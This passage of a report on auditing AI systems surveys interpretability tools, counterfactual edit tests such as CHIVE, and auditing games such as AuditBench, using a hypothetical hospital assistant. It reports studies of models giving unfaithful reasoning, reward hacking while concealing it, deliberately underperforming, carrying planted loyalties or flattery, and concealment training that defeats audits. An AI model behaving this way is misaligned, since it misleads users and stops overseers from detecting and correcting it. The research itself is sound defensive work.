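The lens can list only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists from later layers. Anthropic did this work on its own models, but outsiders can run the method on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* attempts to reproduce a small example.

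### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. In its simplest form, it learns by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i,\qquad \hat h=\sum_i a_i d_i$$

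Each feature i has a direction d_i of length 1 and a strength a_i, which is zero or positive. The first term penalises the difference between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4). Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, so at λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with strength 5 and a loss of 0.5. The training objective can therefore favour one feature for a common combination, such as pregnancy with high blood pressure, over a separate feature for each.

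This can make features narrower than the concepts people care about. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder, which also learns sparse features but uses them to predict what a layer does to its input. They looked for a feature that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "during". They tried twelve prompts that the model completes with this word, and no feature was active on all of them. They also describe absorption, in which specific features take over part of a general one and leave gaps in it. An example is a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

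Names are another source of error. People usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most, and Ameisen and colleagues misnamed several this way. They labeled one "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find such mistakes because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The same check is impossible for a feature such as "the user is poor", because nobody can list every message that suggests a low income.

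Training a set of features also takes a lot of compute. An auditor who already knows she is looking for income can train a probe with much less, so the case for an autoencoder is strongest when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

### Presence and use

If a probe gives a probability of 0.82 for low income, someone can estimate the patient's income from the activation, but the model may not use this information. The patient's mention of the two buses is in the context, so traces of it will be in the activations. A probe may combine these traces with other clues in a way the model never does.

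To test use, the auditor changes the activation while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. She can suppress a concept, strengthen it, or swap it for another. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for low income, this removes it:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

If the assistant then stops suggesting the cheaper treatment, the estimate probably influenced its advice. She should also change the activity by the same amount in a random direction, because any large disturbance can change an answer. If removing the estimate doesn't change the advice, the evidence is weaker, since the model may reach the same result in another way.

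Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to distinguish information that is merely present in a model's internal activity from information the model uses. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens listed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into two parts, one built from up to 16 lens directions and one containing everything else. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, rescaled to the same size. A probe trained on the remainder might still identify the concept, although that part has almost no effect on what the model reports.

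A reading can also miss information that the model uses. In another test, the model continued a past-tense story in the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model when the events took place, "past" did appear while it was reading the same story. So if "poor" and "income" are both missing from the list, the auditor still can't conclude that income had no effect.

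Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts in the lens to the contents of a "global workspace", which in a theory from neuroscience holds the information the brain makes available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked these representations, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. The lens may therefore be more useful for advice that requires several steps of reasoning than for a fact the model recalls.

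### How an attribution graph works

The tools so far read one activation at a time. An attribution graph traces a sequence of steps from prompt to answer. The best-known study is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. It had 30 million features.
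2. Run it on one prompt. Copy the attention pattern from the real model, and add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
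5. Name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Suppress or swap a group in the real model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by a connection weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

A feature's input is the sum of the effects arriving at it. In an invented example, a feature for a pregnancy complication receives 3.0 from "pregnant", 1.2 from "high blood pressure", 0.2 from "headache" and 0.6 from error nodes. Its input is 5.0, and the 12% that comes from error nodes has no interpretable source.

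Error nodes make the substitute's output match the real model's exactly on the prompt under study, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Only the last step tests whether they do, and the test is coarse because the researchers change whole groups of features at once. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

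### Arithmetic, and answers worked out backwards

The example in which Claude said it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but did something else, comes from this research. In the graph, the model's rough estimate of 92 comes from features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and the final 5 comes from a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately.

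The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the graph. This is better evidence of what the feature does than its name, because it shows the feature affecting an answer in a text that doesn't look like a sum.

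Another case shows how a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer and got 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" made this answer less likely. When the user suggested a different result, the model's reasoning led to that result instead. On a problem it could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

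In a planted-hint test, researchers can infer from a changed answer only that the hint had an effect. Here the graph also shows how the hint entered the calculation, but not why the model used it. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that may explain some false statements. When someone asks the assistant a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are suppressed and the model answers "Basketball". For an invented name, Michael Batkin, they stay active, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently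 at random, such as chess.

The same familiarity features were weakly active in a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It had apparently learned his name but not his papers. Strongly suppressing the features eventually made it decline to answer.

If drug names work the same way, the assistant might be more likely to invent a dose for a drug with a familiar name than for one it has rarely seen. This would need to be tested separately. The explanation is incomplete even for people's names, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Changes to the features' activity also had to be much larger than their normal activity to have an effect, which suggests that other parts of the model are involved.

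### A medical case

In the example closest to the hospital's assistant, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Told to pick one more symptom to ask about, the model chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. Pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that it had also represented.

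A clinician could use such a graph to check which findings counted most. However, this was a textbook case. In a harder case, involving a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain. The graph did not show whether the model had chosen this question to distinguish between two diagnoses or because one of them is life-threatening. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the results don't justify relying on a model's medical answers without an expert.

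### How often the graphs give insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases were selected from these successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model computed. Researchers can move on to another prompt when a graph is unclear, but an auditor has to explain the recommendation a patient complained about.

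Ameisen and colleagues explain several of the failures:

- **Attention:** The method copies the attention pattern without explaining it. When the model correctly chose option B for the year World War II ended, the graph showed only that it had used the letter B from the prompt, not how it had picked out 1945.
- **Unexplained activity:** When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes. The graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.
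- **Inactive features:** A graph displays only active features. An invented answer may depend on "can't answer" features that something else has switched off, so researchers have to know which missing features to look for.
- **Complexity:** The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, and the reduced one tens of thousands.

The referral case could involve all four. The assistant reads a long file and then chooses between two options, so much of the computation is probably attention moving information from the relevant entries.

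### Activation oracles

An activation oracle replaces graphs and word lists with answers in plain language. It is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The auditor records activations from the target model and gives the oracle a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula for inserting an activation h at a placeholder:

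$$\tilde r=r+s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

r is the oracle's own activation at that position, and s, normally 1, sets the strength of the insertion. The formula keeps the direction of h but gives it the same length as r, so the oracle receives numbers in the range it learned to handle.

Oracles can learn not to report a concept. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on their secret-keeping copies of the model. Among copies trained to give clues, oracles trained on a copy hiding a given word named that word in only 35% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. They had expected each oracle to be especially good at detecting the word its own copy was hiding.

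A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles at a rate well above chance. When the researchers undid the extra training in the oracles' middle layers, the probability of the right word rose again. So the oracles contained the information but had learned not to state it. The experiments used only one 8-billion-parameter model and five secret words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret. Even so, an auditor who trains an oracle on the model she suspects should also use one trained on the original model.

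An oracle's stated confidence doesn't reveal such errors. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per method. In one method, the oracle named the word without a list to choose from and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, the researchers gave it the 20 candidates and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

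| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | AUROC, stated confidence | Accuracy, 20 candidates | AUROC, candidate probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 53% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 55% | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle almost always gave its confidence as 100%. When it answered without a list of candidates, most of its wrong answers were blank or generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list ruled out. The best way to estimate confidence without a list was to ask the oracle 20 times and use the share of matching answers. Five words with known answers were enough to tune this method.

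An auditor should therefore ask whether the patient's income is low, middle or high, rather than what the assistant thinks of her. This doesn't help an auditor who has no idea what the model might have inferred. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of the oracles' free-form answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

The same work warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text behind the activations and answer from that. This can't produce a right answer in the secret-word task, because the word never appears in the text. But in the hospital case, an oracle might recover the detail about the two buses from the activations and infer a low income itself, even if the assistant had inferred nothing. So the auditor would still have to alter the income direction in the assistant and see whether its advice changed.

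### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder has two parts. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so people don't have to supply correct descriptions as training examples.

Descriptions can express relationships that a list of single words can't, such as "the patient may be unable to afford the drug". They take much more computation to produce than a lens reading, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may invent details that have no basis in the activation. Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the two parts are trained together and could end up using wording that identifies an activation without describing it correctly. To test a claim in the description, an auditor can delete or reverse it and reconstruct the activation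 again. If the new reconstruction is just as accurate, the description gives no evidence for the claim. If it is less accurate, the claim carried information, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the claim is true or whether the model used it.

### Models built to be interpretable

A developer could instead train a model from the start to base its outputs on named concepts. The hospital's assistant might have to score "test results", "severity of symptoms" and "earlier doctor's opinion", and base its advice on these scores alone. Staff could read and change the scores, much as they can with the urgent-care clinic's formula for chest pain. They would not need a substitute model that only approximates the real one.

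The concept names would still need testing. During training, the model could learn to encode other information in the severity score, such as the patient's income, if this improved its predictions. And if the designers added another channel for whatever the named concepts leave out, that channel would be as hard to interpret as the error nodes in an attribution graph. An outside evaluator could vary income in the files while keeping the symptoms the same, and see whether the severity score changed. She could then set the score by hand and check that the advice changed as the score's name implies. She would also have to compare the model's accuracy with that of an ordinary model of similar size, because clear reasons would be of little use to a hospital if the advice were worse.

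## Checking an explanation by changing the input

An attribution score, a stated reason and a reading of activations can all be wrong, but each implies something about what the model would do with a different input. If the assistant advised against referral because of the earlier doctor's note, deleting the note should make it more likely to recommend referral. A counterfactual test checks this by changing one thing in the input, running the model again and measuring how the output changes. A hospital can run this test even on a closed model.

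### The procedure

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction, such as "without the note, the assistant will recommend referral at least 20 percentage points more often".
2. Choose what to count. Write a yes-or-no question that someone can answer from a single output, such as "Does this answer recommend referral?", and keep it for the whole test.
3. Edit one factor.
4. Hold the rest fixed, including the model version, the instructions, the retrieved passages and the sampling settings.
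5. Run both versions many times and compare the rates.
6. Try to refute the result with further edits, for which rival explanations predict a different outcome.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed judging an explanation by its simulatability, meaning how well it lets a reader predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The explanations they tested often led to wrong predictions, and plausible ones did no better than others. For longer outputs, the reader has to predict a property of the text rather than its exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it includes the key event in every news summary. A reader can then predict that its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

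Sampling is random, so the answer may change even if nobody edits the input. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, therefore ask how an edit changes the probability of an outcome. They also note that the result depends on what replaces the removed text. Deleting the earlier doctor's note tests whether the note matters at all, while replacing it with a neutral note by the same doctor tests whether the opinion in it matters.

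Switching off random sampling does not solve this problem, and Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Without sampling, the model always gives the more probable answer, which can hide or exaggerate the effect of an edit. An edit that lowers the probability of advice against referral from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change any answers, but one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 would reverse all of them.

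The same tests can reveal causes that an explanation leaves out. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) edited medical questions, collected 50 responses to each, and compared the effect of each factor with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

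### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the procedure. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026. It finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user conversations, then looks for the causes:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
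2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for each response.
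4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator and judge, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random number from 0 up to but not including 1 by a parameter named "max", rounds the result down and adds a parameter named "min". With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator suspected that the parameter names had misled the model and renamed them "a" and "b" without changing how the function works. Gemma then made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

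The difference between the two rates, with an approximate 95% interval, is:

$$\frac{26}{30}-\frac{1}{30}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.867\times 0.133}{30}+\frac{0.033\times 0.967}{30}}\;\approx\;0.83\pm 0.14$$

The renaming therefore reduced the error rate by about 70 to 97 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals of this kind are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives about 62 to 92 points. Both intervals lead to the same conclusion because the effect is so large.

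Small effects need far more runs. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that an edit raises a rate from 10% to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs for each version is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times 0.90+0.15\times 0.85)}{0.05^2}\approx 682$$

She would need roughly 700 runs of each version. With 30 runs of each, she would expect the outcome about three times in one version and four or five times in the other, and chance alone often produces such a gap.

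### Testing rival explanations

The investigator also tested other explanations for Gemma's error. These are some of the edits that Karvonen and colleagues report:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, without the surrounding code | 93% |
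| Original names, with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

The error was just as common without the surrounding code. Names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also misled the model, which supports the original explanation.

Two of the other conclusions are weaker. The investigator rejected the idea that Gemma had noticed the bug and kept quiet to be helpful, since the error persisted when the user asked about bugs. But that request halved the error rate, with an approximate interval of 22 to 65 points for the reduction, so it clearly mattered, even if the names mattered more. The investigator also concluded that the comment did not overcome the effect of the names. The comment may still have helped, because the interval runs from a 7-point increase in errors to a 33-point reduction. Karvonen and colleagues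 treat only the measured rates as ground truth, not the investigator's explanations.

CHIVE also found stated reasons that failed such tests. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous.

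### How a test can mislead

An edit is confounded if it changes more than the intended factor. Replacing the doctor's note may also make the file shorter or remove a diagnosis. *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' answers, breaks down the effect of an imperfect rewrite in a way that can be simplified to:

$$d_{\text{measured}}=d_{\text{intended}}+d_{\text{relevant content}}+d_{\text{other changes}}+\text{noise}$$

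More runs reduce noise but not confounding. If two different edits of the same factor give different results, that suggests confounding. *RATE* (2024) describes another check, in which a model rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites it again to change that attribute back. If the scores don't return to their original level, the rewriting has changed something else. Even in CHIVE, a judge model flagged about a tenth of the edits as confounded.

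Changing an input can also make it unrealistic. If an auditor deletes a patient's age, or changes the sex in a file that mentions a pregnancy, the assistant may react to the gap or the contradiction. It might ask for the missing information or decline to answer, and both would lower the referral rate. The auditor can look for such replies and, as a control, blank out a field that should not matter. If this has the same effect, the assistant is probably reacting to the gap.

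When factors interact, changing them one at a time gives a misleading picture. In Gemma's case, replacing "max" alone reduced the error rate by 70 points and replacing "min" alone reduced it by 80. Together these reductions come to 150 points, although the rate can't fall by more than 87. The error depended mostly on the two names occurring together, and the size of this interaction is:

$$0.87-0.17-0.07+0.03=0.66$$

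The opposite pattern occurs with redundant text, such as a note and a guideline that contain the same false dose. Auditors have to test combinations to detect either pattern. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in all 32 combinations for each of 19 clinical cases, and ran every prompt 25 times.

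Some outputs are so unstable that almost any edit changes them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. Auditors can spot this problem when a trivial edit, such as a different line break, changes how often an output appears by as much as the edit they are testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further checks. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance, and a positive control introduces a change with a known effect, which the test should detect.

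Running many experiments also makes a false alarm more likely. If 15 edits have no effect and each is tested independently with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

### Do interpretability tools help predict the results?

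Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to evaluate activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. A predictor model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, once without tools and once with up to five calls to one of the tools.

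The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and allowing more tool calls did not help.

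The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but almost never the link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 3 (0.6%). Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change Gemma's choice.

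The comparison is limited to two target models and to predictors that could only read activations. Predictors able to alter activations or the prompt could have nearly run the experiment themselves. The pipeline also chose the behaviours, so they were frequent, had causes that a clean edit could reveal, and were mostly simple mistakes or odd choices. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models, as in AuditBench. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses such tools to investigate questions that a simple edit cannot settle. They still think the tools can be valuable, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

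### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to whether a given edit to the input would change their own behaviour. They then tested the models on a task that was not in the training data, in which a user describes a conflict and gives an opinion about who was at fault. The model had to predict whether its verdict would change if the user's opinion were removed.

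Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether its verdict would change. After training, it recognised 82% of the cases in which the verdict would change and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. The larger model always answered no before training, and afterwards it still recognised only 11% of the changes. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were often specific, confident and wrong.

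Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that the models were using information about themselves that other models lacked. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the same data about Llama, also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reached a different result with Qwen3.6-27B. It trained the model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, partly with CHIVE-type experiments. The observer scored an average AUROC of 0.907 at detecting problems such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer had access to information the others lacked. The work covers a single target model, and one test has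 only 40 examples. The two projects also used different tasks, so it remains unclear when models have this advantage. A trained model could help an auditor decide which edits to try first, although she doesn't need it to predict the result of an edit she can run.

### The postcode test in the hospital

Suppose a patient from a poor district complains that the assistant advised against referral because of where she lives. The auditor predicts that a postcode from an affluent district will raise the referral rate. She runs each version of the file 100 times, with these invented results:

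| Version of the file | Runs recommending referral | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | Baseline |
| Original, second batch | 14 | Null test |
| Affluent postcode | 31 | Main test |
| Second affluent postcode | 29 | Check that the first was not a special case |
| Postcode from another poor district | 13 | Check that a new postcode alone has no effect |
| Affluent postcode equally far from the specialist | 28 | Test whether distance explains the result |
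| Original postcode, clearly abnormal test result | 94 | Positive control |

The main difference is 19 points, with an approximate interval of 8 to 30. The other edits support the explanation. The assistant treats this file differently depending on the district, and travel distance doesn't seem to be the reason.

To check whether the problem affects other patients, the auditor prepares two versions of each of 300 files and runs each version ten times. The average referral rate is 40% with poor postcodes and 44% with affluent ones. Runs of the same file are not independent, so she follows Miller's advice and calculates one difference per file. If these differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√300, or about 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. If she treated all 6,000 runs as independent, the interval would be too narrow, at 1.5 to 6.5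 points.

If she had set a margin of 3 points beforehand, she could report that the postcode has an effect, but she would need more files to tell whether the effect exceeds the margin. She could report that the assistant passes only if the whole interval lay within the margin, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a similar but much larger test, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having a high income, even though the clinical details were the same.

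The hospital can't assume that such results apply to its own assistant. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested three models on dental X-rays. Adding demographic details changed the type of referral in 6.2% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 3.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To interpret these rates, a reader needs to know how often each model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

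### What the test leaves unknown

The auditor still can't tell the patient for certain that her postcode changed the answer she received. In the invented figures, 88 of 100 runs advised against referral with her own postcode and 69 did so with the affluent one. Ignoring sampling error, between 19 and 31 of those 88 answers would have been different with the affluent postcode, but the patient's may not have been one of them.

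The test also doesn't show the mechanism inside the model. The assistant may have inferred a low income from the postcode, or it may have learned to associate the district with fewer referrals without estimating anyone's income. Either mechanism could produce the same referral rates. To tell them apart, the auditor would need access to the model's activations or further edits, such as stating the patient's income in the file.

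The results apply to the files, instructions and model version she tested. A postcode that has no effect on the output for patients with chest pain might affect it for patients with a rare disease, and a model update could change the result for everyone. Like the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, her edits miss any factor that nobody proposed, such as the earlier doctor's writing style.

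## Searching for behaviour the model does not disclose

The postcode test began with a complaint. Suppose instead that the hospital's assistant recommends one manufacturer's drug whenever two drugs are equally suitable. Each recommendation is medically sound, so no patient complains and no clinician asks for reasons. If someone did ask, the assistant could truthfully answer that the drug suits the patient. The fault shows only across many patients, and an auditor would have to think to look for it.

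Methods that explain an output need an output that someone has questioned, and counterfactual tests need a factor that someone has proposed. To find a problem nobody has seen yet, an auditor has to search, and random prompts are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share q of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations all miss it is:

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n$$

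If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000, an auditor who samples 1,000 conversations will miss it 37% of the time, and she would need about 3,000 to reduce that to 5%. If the behaviour depends on something absent from her prompts, such as the name of a particular clinic, she will not find it however many she runs. She also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears.

### Auditing games

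An auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden problem or has one that her search missed. Researchers therefore test search methods with auditing games. They train a model to behave in a certain way, and usually not to admit it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The auditors get a set of tools and a limited budget, and the researchers count how often the auditors find the behaviour.

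Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model a tendency to reward hack (to get a high score in training without doing what the score is meant to measure) and trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and it applies only to this one model. The teams couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

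Auditors have done worse in other games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits also missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured.

### AuditBench

To compare tools on more than one or two models, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the audit many times. They started from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

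They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method, which had it imitate evasive answers, or a stronger one, which also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

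The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged at least one of them correct. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

In every configuration, the agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model and set the model's instructions. Three black-box tools let it prompt the model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's answer and the model had to continue from them. With user sampling, the model wrote what a user might say next. With text completion, it continued plain text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions of these tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results.

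| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty, a white-box tool | 22.3% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |

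The five white-box tools were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. They helped most on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, where the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment method, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

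Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. In audits of the version trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with assisted text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped to find this, but assisted user sampling did. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies.

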